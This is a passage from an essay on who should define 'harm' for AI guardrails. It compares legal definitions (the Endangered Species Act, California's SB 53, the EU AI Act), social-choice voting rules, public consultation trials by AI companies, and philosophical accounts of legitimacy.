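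The new policy can be reviewed in the same way. Some replies in the Federal Register notice say that "take" applies only to actions that cause actual injury or death, while others add that the act must be intentional and aimed at a particular animal. A farmer who accidentally poisons a condor has therefore "taken" it under the first definition but not the second. The notice also accepts that a boat fishing for unprotected salmon can "take" endangered salmon by accident, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of intent. The plaintiffs' lawyers can show a judge both passages.

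A company could change what a guardrail counts as harm as much by retraining the model as by revising a written definition, but after retraining nobody would have an old and a new text to compare. Critics would have to notice that some answers had changed and work out whether a change in the definition was the cause.

However, being able to object gave the public little influence. The agencies held that the Act had a single best meaning, which they had to follow. On that view, evidence about extinctions, salmon or lost investment could hardly affect the decision, however many people sent it in. A group of states urged the agencies to withdraw the proposal (Maryland Attorney General, 2025), but the agencies went ahead. *Pushback Mounts Against Trump’s Attacks on the Endangered Species Act* (Price, 2026) reports that former agency directors from both parties condemned the loss of habitat protection.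 The written text gave opponents something to sue over, and judges will decide whether they succeed.

The deletion also left "harm" undefined again. Lawyers call Scalia's method *noscitur a sociis*, the principle that a word takes its meaning from its neighbours, and it has something in common with how a language model learns what "harm" means. But Scalia relied on nine neighbouring verbs that anyone can read, while a model learns from neighbours spread over billions of pages, so nobody can dispute the list.

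### Harm in two AI laws

Laws on AI now also contain written definitions of harm. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any "serious incident" to the authorities. The table compares the enacted definitions of the two terms.

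| | "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 | "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A foreseeable and material risk of a future event | An event that has happened |
| People | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
| Property | More than $1 billion in damage or loss | "Serious harm", with no amount given |
| Environment | Not listed | Serious harm |
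| Infrastructure | Not listed | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Fundamental rights | Not listed | Breach of EU obligations that protect them |
| Link to the AI | The model will "materially contribute" | The system leads to it "directly or indirectly" |

SB 53 also requires the deaths or damage to come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A thousand deaths spread over a thousand conversations therefore can't count.

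California's legislators addressed the case of the chatbot and the website in SB 53, which excludes risks from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form, unless the other source is an AI model of the same broad kind. A chatbot's developer can therefore point to a public website but not to a competitor's chatbot. This roughly applies the counterfactual definition to websites and the causal one to competitors. Neither definition alone would have produced this compromise, but it may be sensible, since otherwise every AI company could excuse itself by pointing at the others.

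Neither definition would cover an ordinary smack that followed a chatbot's advice. In California, there would be too few victims and none of the listed conduct. In the EU, a sting that fades in a minute is hardly serious harm to health, and bans on smacking are national laws rather than EU ones. If the child ended up in hospital, that could be a serious incident in the EU, provided the chatbot counted as a high-risk system, but it would still fall far short of a catastrophic risk in California.

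Anyone can follow how these definitions changed. The European Commission's 2021 draft included near misses, events that "might have led" to death or serious damage. The final Act covers only events that did, but it also adds fundamental rights. California's law requires a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". That review doesn't include "catastrophic risk", so anyone who wants to change its threshold of 50 has to persuade the legislature.

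The EU text still uses the word "harm" to define harm, which leaves regulators and courts to decide whether months of anxiety qualify as "serious harm to a person's health." California's figures are easier to apply, but they are less precise than they look because "serious injury" and "materially contribute" also need interpretation.

### Who writes a specification and who can read it

Most people can read the sentence about killing or injuring wildlife, but far fewer could find the disputed assumption in Richens and colleagues' formula, and a specification for a real AI system might contain thousands of such lines. The designers could publish a plain-English version beside it, but the verifier would check only the formal one, so people who relied on the English could miss a mistake in translation.

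Private bodies often write the technical detail. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through committees of experts. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half of the members of the AI committee came from companies or consultancies. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned in 2021 that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, and that the European Parliament could not veto the resulting standards.

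The public may not be able to read the standards for free, because standards bodies sell them. Four European toy safety standards had for years defined in writing what makes a toy harmful to a child. When two campaign groups asked the European Commission for free copies, it refused. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled for the groups, holding that such standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

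At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies also promised to set their own thresholds for when severe risks would be intolerable, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds too. Both pledges called for outside input.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers and safety organisations have in practice taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They cite Starr, who thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure a risk, and elected bodies and regulators should decide how much of it to accept. The principle is sound, but Starr, an engineer, did more than measure risk himself. A footnote in their paper records that he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people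 a year, reasoning that people normally accept such risks in everyday life. That reasoning also treats putting up with a risk as accepting it, but someone who lives beside a busy road may have nowhere else to go.

Consultation can change what a threshold covers. Raman and colleagues' first draft covered only malicious uses of AI. After two workshops with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, they extended it to harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. Their final definition of intolerable risk includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". This would be very hard to turn into a formal condition, because one group may have campaigned for a change that another finds unwelcome. They also warn that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range. A threshold of one in a million is of limited use if the estimate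 runs from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

A formal specification can also fail to capture a rule that a group has agreed on in words. Suppose 100 parents decide that a chatbot must not help anyone humiliate a child. An engineer needs a condition that a program can check, and writes "an adult insults a child in front of at least one other person". This misses a father who makes his son wear a sign about wetting the bed, and it includes a football coach whose teasing the whole team enjoys. A verifier could correctly prove that the chatbot never helps bring about the engineer's condition, but the chatbot could still help the father humiliate his son. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write a specification without leaving a substantial gap between it and what people meant.

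To look for gaps, the engineer could ask the parents to judge 50 invented cases and compare their answers with the results of applying the condition. The bed-wetting sign would probably reveal a mistake in the condition. The parents might be evenly divided over the coach, which would show that they had agreed on the word "humiliate" without agreeing on what it covers.

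## Collective procedures for choosing a definition of harm

The hundred parents could vote on the case of the football coach, but the next hard case would divide them again. To settle many cases at once, they need a procedure for choosing the wording of H, the risk threshold, or the weight each source gets in training. Since 2025 a British government agency has been paying researchers to design such procedures.

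### Britain's research programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed it at first. In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from law, economics and the social sciences, for up to 18 months from March 2025. ARIA wanted research on how groups could deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risks, and how they could bargain when they cannot reconcile their differences. It also wanted methods for finding a society's "risk curve", a graph of how often people will accept accidents of each size. Engineers already use such curves for nuclear power and aviation.

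ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a later programme page, lists six teams that ARIA funded. Two work directly on choosing specifications. Markus Brill leads one on combining people's safety preferences mathematically, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on public deliberation. The other four work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify a system without exposing private data. Brill's team has published a detailed theory of collective consent. The foundation's *Adoption* page describes its work designing and coordinating deliberations about formal specifications but gives no results.

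The programme around these teams has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading models were improving faster than he had expected, so ARIA dropped its £18 million plan to fund a separate machine-learning team. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, added in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that countries had become less likely to agree in time on using "gatekeepers", systems that check other AI systems. She kept the social-science strand and wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

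The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Hardly anyone disputes that a firewall should keep intruders out, so these applications will test the mathematics much more than the procedures for settling disagreements. ARIA also planned a £1 million second phase to evaluate the technology's social effects, with a call for proposals around late 2026.

### Three reasons to reject a definition

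Brill's team works in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a society can decide which options to accept at all, rather than elect a single winner. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they accept. The rule then returns every option that passes, which may be all of them or none, and somebody else chooses among those later.

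The paper gives three reasons to reject an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

Under an approval threshold, an option passes if at least a fixed share of people, say half, accept it. Dong and colleagues prove that only threshold rules meet all four of these conditions: they judge each option independently of the others, treat people alike, treat equivalent options alike, and never reject an option because it gained a supporter. But a threshold can't distinguish 30 people who each mildly dislike an option, for unrelated reasons, from a close-knit minority of 30 who all think it terrible.

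The disapproval veto core protects such minorities. It adapts an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981, which gives every group a power to block options in proportion to its size. A group S, out of n people, blocks an option c if nobody in S accepts c and

(share of all options that everyone in S prefers to c) > 1 − |S|/n,

where |S| is the number of people in the group. A small group therefore has to agree that nearly everything else would be better.

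### Ten people and ten definitions

Say ten people are choosing among ten definitions of harm to a child, numbered from narrowest to broadest. Definition 1 is "an injury that needs a hospital stay", definition 2 is "an injury that needs medical treatment", and definition 10 is "anything that upsets the child". Seven people accept definitions 1 and 2. The other three think pain should count, so they reject both and rank them last.

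With a threshold of one half, both definitions pass by seven votes to three. The three who vote against make up 30% of the group, so under the veto core they can block a definition if they all prefer more than 70% of the list to it. On a list of ten, all three must prefer the same eight definitions to it. Definitions 1 and 2 both meet this condition, so the three can block them. They can't block a third, because only seven definitions would rank above it. If one of the three finds definition 2 tolerable, that member can't help block it, and the other two can block only a definition that they both rank last.

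The approval-weighted veto core makes a group stronger when an option has fewer supporters. It compares the group with the number of people who accept the option, s, instead of with everybody:

|S|/s > 1 − (share of all options that everyone in S prefers to c).

Seven people accept definition 2, so the three now have a weight of 3/7, or 43%. To block it, they need to prefer only six other definitions to it, and they can block the four definitions they all rank last. The table shows how many definitions groups of different sizes can block if their members reject those definitions and rank them last, while everyone else accepts them.

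| Group, out of ten people | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 |

Under the plain veto core, six people out of ten can't always block a definition they reject, so one can pass even though most people oppose it. The approval-weighted rule prevents this by letting a majority block any definition.

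The drawback is that the approval-weighted rule sometimes leaves no definition. Suppose ten definitions are numbered from narrowest to broadest. Five people prefer narrower definitions and accept 1 to 5, while five others have the opposite ranking and accept 6 to 10. Every definition has five supporters, so all ten pass a threshold of one half. Under the veto core, each side blocks the four definitions it likes least, which leaves 5 and 6, a fairly sensible compromise. Under the approval-weighted rule, each side blocks everything the other accepts, so none are left. Moulin had shown that any rule that gives groups more than proportional blocking power will sometimes produce this result. This is a serious problem for a guardrail that can't run without some H, and the group would need to agree beforehand on what to do if it happens.

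To address the last reason, that a better option exists, Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs and keep the winners, which they call the disapproval Smith set. If there is an option that everybody accepts, only unanimously accepted options pass. They suggest applying this test to the options that pass the approval-weighted rule. I expect the test to favour narrow definitions of harm, because fewer people would object to them.

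 If all ten people can live with definition 2, and nine of them would much rather include pain, the broader definition still fails.

### How the rules did on real choices

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. In the one closest to what a guardrail does, people ranked four AI replies to each of 319 ethically charged prompts and could mark replies as unacceptable. The others cover surveys about real elections, priorities for kidney transplants, policies for self-driving cars, and 600 elections the researchers generated by computer. The table shows how often the two simpler rules let through something they arguably shouldn't have.

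| Dataset | Elections | Veto core passed an option that fewer than half accepted | Half-approval threshold passed an option that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replies | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Political surveys | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney recipients | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Self-driving cars | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the computer-generated elections, the half-approval threshold failed the minority test 115 times out of 600. The veto core could be extremely permissive; in the median political survey, only 4% of voters approved of the least popular option it allowed.

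The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake, as the theorems guarantee. It also passed about as many options as the half-approval threshold, so protecting minorities did not mean rejecting many more options. It did worse on the remaining test. In 175 of the 319 sets of AI replies, there was a reply that everyone accepted, and in most of these sets the approval-weighted rule also passed replies that some people rejected. Adding the pairwise test fixed this, though on the kidney data it often left only about one recipient in 100.

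None of these people were choosing a definition of harm. In the kidney and car datasets, they also didn't say which options they accepted. The researchers inferred that from numerical models of each person's priorities, so the results for those two datasets depend on the threshold the researchers chose for acceptability.

### Voting on thresholds and sources

Bachmann and colleagues would apply social choice at every stage of building an AI system. People would first decide whether to use AI for a given purpose at all. They might conclude, for example, that no automated guardrail should judge parents' questions. They could then help decide how developers collect and select data, who labels it, what training rewards, and how the finished system behaves.

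Bachmann and colleagues point to median rules for choosing a numerical threshold. If five parents want α to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5, the median is 0.5 and the average is 0.7. The parent who wants 1.5 could raise the average to 1.4 by asking for 5, but the median wouldn't change. As long as everyone wants a result close to their own figure, nobody gains by exaggerating. A group could also draw one of ARIA's risk curves by taking the median for each size of accident.

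The proposal leaves open how to choose a harm measure H and its threshold α together. Suppose nine people agree that α should be 0.1 if H counts only injuries and 1 if it counts any deliberate pain. Expecting the injury definition to win, they set α at 0.1, then vote five to four for the pain definition. The guardrail will block a reply that raises the chance of pain from 20% to 22%, which raises the log-odds by 0.12, although all nine would have allowed it.

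If the group chooses the measure first, the four members who wanted to count only injuries can still ask for a threshold so high that pain hardly ever matters, and they may sincerely want one. Their votes would raise the median to the highest threshold that any of the other five chose. The group could instead vote on pairs of a measure and a threshold, such as "any pain, with α at 1". The veto core can be used with pairs, but ten measures and ten thresholds would give members 100 pairs to rank. Pairs also have no natural order from low to high, so the group couldn't take a median.

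Weighting sources is harder still. Suppose three people are dividing the training weight between medical journals, parents' forums and religious writing, and each gives 60% to a different favourite and 20% to each of the others. The median for every source is 20%, which leaves 40% of the weight unassigned. Averaging gives each source a third, but the person who favours forums could raise the forums' share to 47% by claiming to want nothing else. In 2019 Rupert Freeman and colleagues published rules that produce weights adding up to 100% and, under a plausible assumption about what people want, don't reward such claims. Even with a perfect rule, nobody could tell the three voters how giving the forums five more percentage points would change the conception of harm a model learns.

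### Asking a thousand people

Companies have tried simpler procedures on real models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a 2023 trial in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, for a total of 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles by which a model criticises and corrects its own answers during training. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

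The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype.

The trial avoided the hardest disagreements, however. Voters fell into two broad opinion groups, and a statement needed support from both. The final list left out conflicting statements about whether the common good should come before individual liberty. A statement about smacking would probably have been left out too. The list did include clauses against encouraging discrimination, but Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley?* questions whether they are enough to deal with inequalities already in the data.

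A separate pilot with OpenAI came closer to choosing an H. It produced a ranked list of the language model risks that most concern the American public, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*. The organisers meant the list to inform what developers test for and when they release a model.

OpenAI ran a larger exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same replies by following the Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system turned these disagreements into proposed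 amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

The exercise's immediate effect was on a document, and OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Its reviewers also considered dangers that participants had not been asked about, such as mass political persuasion. That is a fair reason for caution about the results, but also a reason to give participants the reviewers' information and ask them again.

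In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers followed this up with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which reports what the same participants wanted a good reply to do or avoid. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could write their own. After cleaning, the dataset held about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The AI replies that Dong and colleagues analysed also came from this dataset. In a check with 982 people, 297 of them new, participants preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

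Written criteria let a reader see what people disagreed about. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted relevant Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The researchers also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which left out both requests. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A developer who trained a guardrail on it would lose much of the disagreement recorded in the longer one.

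### How much power participants had

*Democracy Levels* is a framework for judging how far an organisation has handed its decisions to a democratic process. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) presents it as a set of milestones, and Bachmann and colleagues say it ranges from minimal consultation to substantive collective control.

The company trials belong near the consultation end because the companies chose the subject, interpreted the answers and could ignore them. Anthropic's participants did influence an experimental model, but when the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the trial, about respecting the rights of disabled people. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules that are higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The strictest limits on harm are near the top, so participants had the least power over the rules that most resemble H.

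The procedures also differ in which part of a guardrail they could change.

| Procedure | Where it attaches | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Division of training weight | Corpus | The developer, unless a law or contract binds it |
| Anthropic's 2023 trial | Wording of general principles | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2025 trial | Wording of the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| Veto-core rules | Wording of H | Whoever chooses among the definitions that pass |
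| Median rule | Risk threshold | The group, if the developer agrees to be bound |
| CoVal | Individual replies | Whoever decides how to use the dataset |

It seems best for most public decisions to be about the wording of H, because a definition also applies to cases nobody has thought of yet. Individual replies are easier to judge, since a parent can say that a reply is bad without a theory of harm, but each judgment settles only one case. The AI & Democracy Foundation is exploring an approach between the two, modelled on case law, in which public judgments about particular cases would guide later ones.

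Thresholds have had the least public input, although a median rule would make that input simple to collect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable. It gave the developer 10% for consultation on acceptable risk because the developer had drawn on research and industry forums.

### Who gets invited

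Proportional protection helps large minorities but does almost nothing for very small ones. In a country of 60 million, a random sample of 1,000 people would include, on average, 0.5 members of a religious community of 30,000. The veto core wouldn't protect that community either, because with ten definitions on the list, a group needs more than 10% of the vote to block even one of them, or about 9% under the approval-weighted rule.

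Organisers could invite 50 members of the community to argue their case, without giving each of them a full vote. They could also give the community extra votes, but then somebody has to decide which groups deserve them. Bachmann and colleagues think such decisions should themselves be democratic, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Somebody would then have to decide who sits on the council, but a council would still be better than leaving the choice to a company's research team, because it would have to defend its choice in public.

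Language and age exclude people too. OpenAI required participants to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Young children would again depend on adults to speak for them.

High average agreement with the participants can hide bad results for some of them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses an answer 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall figure of 50%. OpenAI's 80% agreement is also an average, so it doesn't show that the Spec suits Kenyans as well as Americans.

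### Who writes the list

The veto core depends on the share of listed definitions that a group prefers, so whoever writes the list can change the result without changing any votes. In the example with ten people, three could block the two narrowest definitions. If the organisers add ten slight variations on definition 1, the three reject 12 of the 20 definitions but can block only five, so seven that they find unacceptable remain. If the organisers instead add ten definitions that the three like, the three can block five of the original ones.

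Letting participants add options helps only if others get to consider them. In CoVal, participants didn't see the criteria that others wrote, so each of these criteria had only its author's rating. The scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average that only its author rated.

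Another answer is to consider every definition that anyone might plausibly propose. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) develops versions of the veto core for very large sets of written statements. One system it examines is the Habermas machine, in which a language model drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. The paper analyzes whether the 16 drafts the system samples are enough to find common ground. A much larger set would make it harder to rig the list by hand. But if a language model writes the statements, its training affects which definitions are common in the set, so its developer gains some of the power that the list's author had.

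### Lying, holding out and fake voters

Dong and colleagues assume that people vote truthfully, and leave for later work how well their rules hold up when people don't. The veto core limits one kind of lie. If the three people in the example falsely rank a popular rival last, one of the definitions they truly hate moves up to eighth place, where they can no longer block it.

Lying about which definitions one accepts is more tempting. In the earlier example with two sides of five people, if each side could accept six definitions, all ten people would accept definitions 5 and 6. If they all say so, both definitions pass. If only the side that prefers broad definitions hides its willingness to accept 5, then 6 passes alone, which that side likes better. The other side has the same incentive to hide its willingness to accept 6. If both sides do this, the approval-weighted rule selects no definition,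 even though everyone could accept either one. Discussion before the vote might help, since people who have heard each other's reasons could find it harder to reject a definition they could accept.

Whoever runs an online vote also has to keep out fake participants. The median resists them fairly well. If 1,000 real people vote on α and somebody adds 100 fakes who all ask for zero, the result falls to about the 45th percentile of the real answers. That shift could matter if opinion is sharply split, but fakes could do much more damage under a unanimity rule, where a single one can block agreement.

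Organisers may want to use AI to summarise arguments or moderate discussions so that many more people can take part. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports this, but says that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and does not yet show that such tools work reliably elsewhere. It also warns that models can flatten differences between people's preferences and give power to whoever controls the models. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation. A summariser that has learned a narrow meaning of "harm" could report a parent's account of humiliation as a complaint about manners, and the people voting on a definition would not know that the parent had described a harm.

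## What legitimacy each route can claim

A definition of harm is legitimate if even people who think it is wrong have a reason to accept it. Suppose a majority decides in an honest vote that any deliberate pain counts as harm. A mother who voted the other way will get "no prediction" when she asks how to smack her son, and she may ask why the vote should bind her. Telling her that the definition is correct won't help, because she disagrees. Nor would its being correct justify binding her to it if a single engineer had imposed it on everybody.

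The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimate" more loosely, for any authority that the people under it believe to be legitimate. A company could establish this kind of legitimacy with a user survey. But people can go along with a rule out of habit or without knowing it exists, and few parents will know that a guardrail has a definition of harm.

### Reasons to accept a rule one dislikes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys the grounds on which a rule might bind people who oppose it. John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it, but he counted living in a country and using its roads as tacit consent. David Hume replied that most states began in violence and that a poor man who stays where he was born has hardly agreed to anything. He compared this man to one carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who doesn't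 accept the captain's rule just by not jumping into the sea.

Defenders of fair procedure do not require agreement. They hold that a decision binds people, whatever its content, because each of them had an equal part in making it. David Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair. Thomas Christiano and others answer that democracy publicly treats people as equals in a way that nothing else does.

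John Rawls wanted political power to be publicly justified. He thought citizens may use it over one another only under a constitution whose essentials they could all reasonably endorse. Some later philosophers ask only that people converge on a rule, each for their own reasons. An atheist and a preacher could both accept a ban on burning a child with a cigarette, for different reasons, but they might not both accept a ban on smacking.

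Good results are another possible ground for legitimacy. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by the happiness they produce. In Joseph Raz's subtler version, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. A poison hotline passes this test because every caller wants the child to live. A guardrail that refuses advice on smacking passes it only for parents who already have good reason not to smack, and people disagree about whether parents have such reason. John Stuart Mill's version lets society restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, so anyone who defends a guardrail in Mill's terms must first define harm, which is the term in dispute.

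Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) applies such tests to the software that increasingly governs what people see and do online. Lazar asks whether this power does good, whether its holders follow proper procedures in using it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. He finds it very hard to see how the most powerful AI systems, which nobody can fully inspect, could meet even a basic demand for publicity. He also asks on what basis AI labs consider themselves democratically authorised to build such systems.

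Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, similarly argues that AI must meet a standard of public justification where it shapes a society's basic institutions. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025, listed on PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page), Gabriel and Keeling argue that following human intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, is too vague a goal for an AI system, and that developers should align it with principles that come out of a fair process. On that view, a fair process would have to define "harmless" before anyone trained a model to meet that standard.

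### Words that generations have tested

In the 1950s, the philosopher J. L. Austin made perhaps the best argument for a learned meaning, though he was not writing about machines. In *A Plea for Excuses*, he observed that the common stock of words holds the distinctions people have found worth drawing over many generations. He expected these distinctions to be sounder and subtler, at least in practical matters, than any a philosopher could invent in an armchair.

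One of his examples is a man who means to shoot his own donkey. If he shoots his neighbour's because he takes it for his own, he shoots it by mistake. If he aims at his own but the animals move as he fires and he hits his neighbour's, he shoots it by accident. Few English speakers could define the two words, but most can tell the cases apart.

"Harm" has the same kind of hidden structure. A dentist can hurt a patient without harming her, and a man who is swindled is harmed even if he feels no pain. Speakers know that a nurse who vaccinates a toddler isn't harming him, without needing a stated exception for vaccines. A committee writing a definition would have to correct it many times before it covered what a model can learn from ordinary sentences.

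An older argument defends custom against legislation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) recounts Aristotle's view that a man might be a safer ruler than the written law, but not safer than customary law. Friedrich Hayek preferred the slow growth of common law to designed statutes. Edmund Burke, writing against the French revolutionaries in 1790, distrusted each person's private stock of reason and recommended "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". A practice that many generations have lived with has been applied to more cases than any drafter can foresee, and people have had time to drop or change the parts that worked badly.

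A corpus also has far more authors than any law. Britain's House of Commons has 650 members, and a few government lawyers write most of the bills it votes on, while millions of people have written publicly about raising children. A model can learn a minority's sense of "harm" and keep it alongside the majority's, whereas a side that gets 49% in a vote may get nothing. It is also much harder for a lobbyist to change how millions of people use a word than to win over a committee.

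### What the writers never agreed to

However, posting an opinion is different from voting on how a model should behave. A woman who posts that smacking is harmful is usually trying to persuade a reader, comfort a friend or win an argument. She may also think that chatbots should answer parents' questions about smacking. In a vote, she could express that view and would be counted once, whereas a corpus records only her view of smacking and counts her each time she posts.

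Someone who wrote on a parenting forum in 2009 could not have foreseen that a company would use the post to help decide which answers strangers may read, so she did not knowingly authorize that use. Website owners who object can now block crawlers, but copies of their old pages remain. A community that manages to withdraw its writing loses its influence over the meaning of "harm" but is still subject to the guardrail. Because withdrawing means losing that influence, the fact that others stayed is poor evidence that they agreed.

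The appeal to custom is stronger, but it proves less than Burke wanted. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone reported that the old common law allowed a husband to give his wife "moderate correction". The practice had lasted for centuries, while wives could not vote and owned little in their own names, so its survival was good evidence that it suited husbands. Custom filters out bad practices only if the people they hurt can help to change them, which small children have never been able to do.

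A corpus falls somewhat short of custom. English judges enforced a local custom only if it was reasonable and people had followed it peaceably and without a break since time immemorial. Most of a web corpus dates from the last thirty years, machines produce a growing share of it, and nobody has tested whether the usage in it is reasonable.

Austin warned that superstition, error and fantasy get into ordinary language and sometimes survive there, so he called it the first word on a subject but not the last. If two people knew the whole story and still described it differently, he wanted to find out why, because they may be classifying the world in different ways. A guardrail has to return a result within seconds, so it averages over such disagreements without examining them.

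Nobody gave reasons for the resulting definition, so it fails Rawls's test and probably Lazar's. Critics make a similar complaint about the common law, even though its judges do give reasons. Waldron (2016), in *Notes to The Rule of Law*, lists the familiar charges that it is opaque, develops ad hoc, is hard to predict and applies new rulings to people who have already acted. Bentham said that judges made law the way a man makes it for his dog, by waiting until the dog does something he dislikes and then beating it. A parent similarly learns what a guardrail counts as harm when it refuses a request, though a refusal is much milder than a beating.

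Good results may be the best remaining justification for using a learned meaning of harm. If it handles unusual cases better than any text a committee could write, parents and children are better off. Nearly everyone could agree that it had done so in cases involving dentists and vaccinations, but with smacking, people would have to agree on what counts as harm before they could judge the results.

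Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are pessimistic about both routes. They examined crowdsourced judgments, training on human feedback, and written constitutions for AI, according to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a summary from their research group, MINT. They argue that when reasonable people disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct or makes that answer politically legitimate. So if a learned meaning lacks authority, it does not follow that a written one has it.

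### A king who could not make law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained what written rules can offer by imagining a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex finds that he is bad at generalising, so he decides disputes one at a time and hopes that rules will emerge. After hundreds of judgments, neither he nor his subjects can find a pattern. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. His later attempts are retroactive, unclear, contradictory, impossible to obey or constantly changing. When he finally publishes a good code, he ignores it in his own judgments.

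A guardrail with a learned meaning resembles Rex's case-by-case judgments, except that its answers probably do follow a pattern, though nobody can state it. A parent who wants to know in advance what it will refuse is no better off than Rex's subjects were under his secret code.

Fuller's requirements for law are the reverse of Rex's failures. Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to follow and fairly stable, and officials should apply them as announced. Fuller saw a bargain here between government and citizens. A government that publishes its rules assures citizens that it will judge them by those rules, and they have less reason to obey if it doesn't. A company that published H could give the same assurance. Parents could read the sentence that governs their questions, learn who wrote it, propose a better one, and know that it applies equally to the company's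 executives.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks Fuller's list needs a matching list of procedures, such as hearings in which people can confront the evidence and argue their side. *Rule of law a basic account* includes such procedures in its definition of publicity, which requires officials to explain on reasonable demand how they applied a rule and to let the person they are coercing argue about it. Putting a specification on a website would not meet either requirement.

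H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's main opponent, had a more basic complaint. He regarded the eight requirements as rules of good craftsmanship, and said that poisoning has such rules too. A tyrant can issue clear, public and stable laws, and the requirements don't include having the right to make them. Fuller doubted that real tyrants would keep meeting the requirements, since secrecy and retroactive laws are so useful to them. But Hart's point seems right for a company, which could easily publish clear, stable rules that nobody had authorised it to make.

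### Who holds the pen

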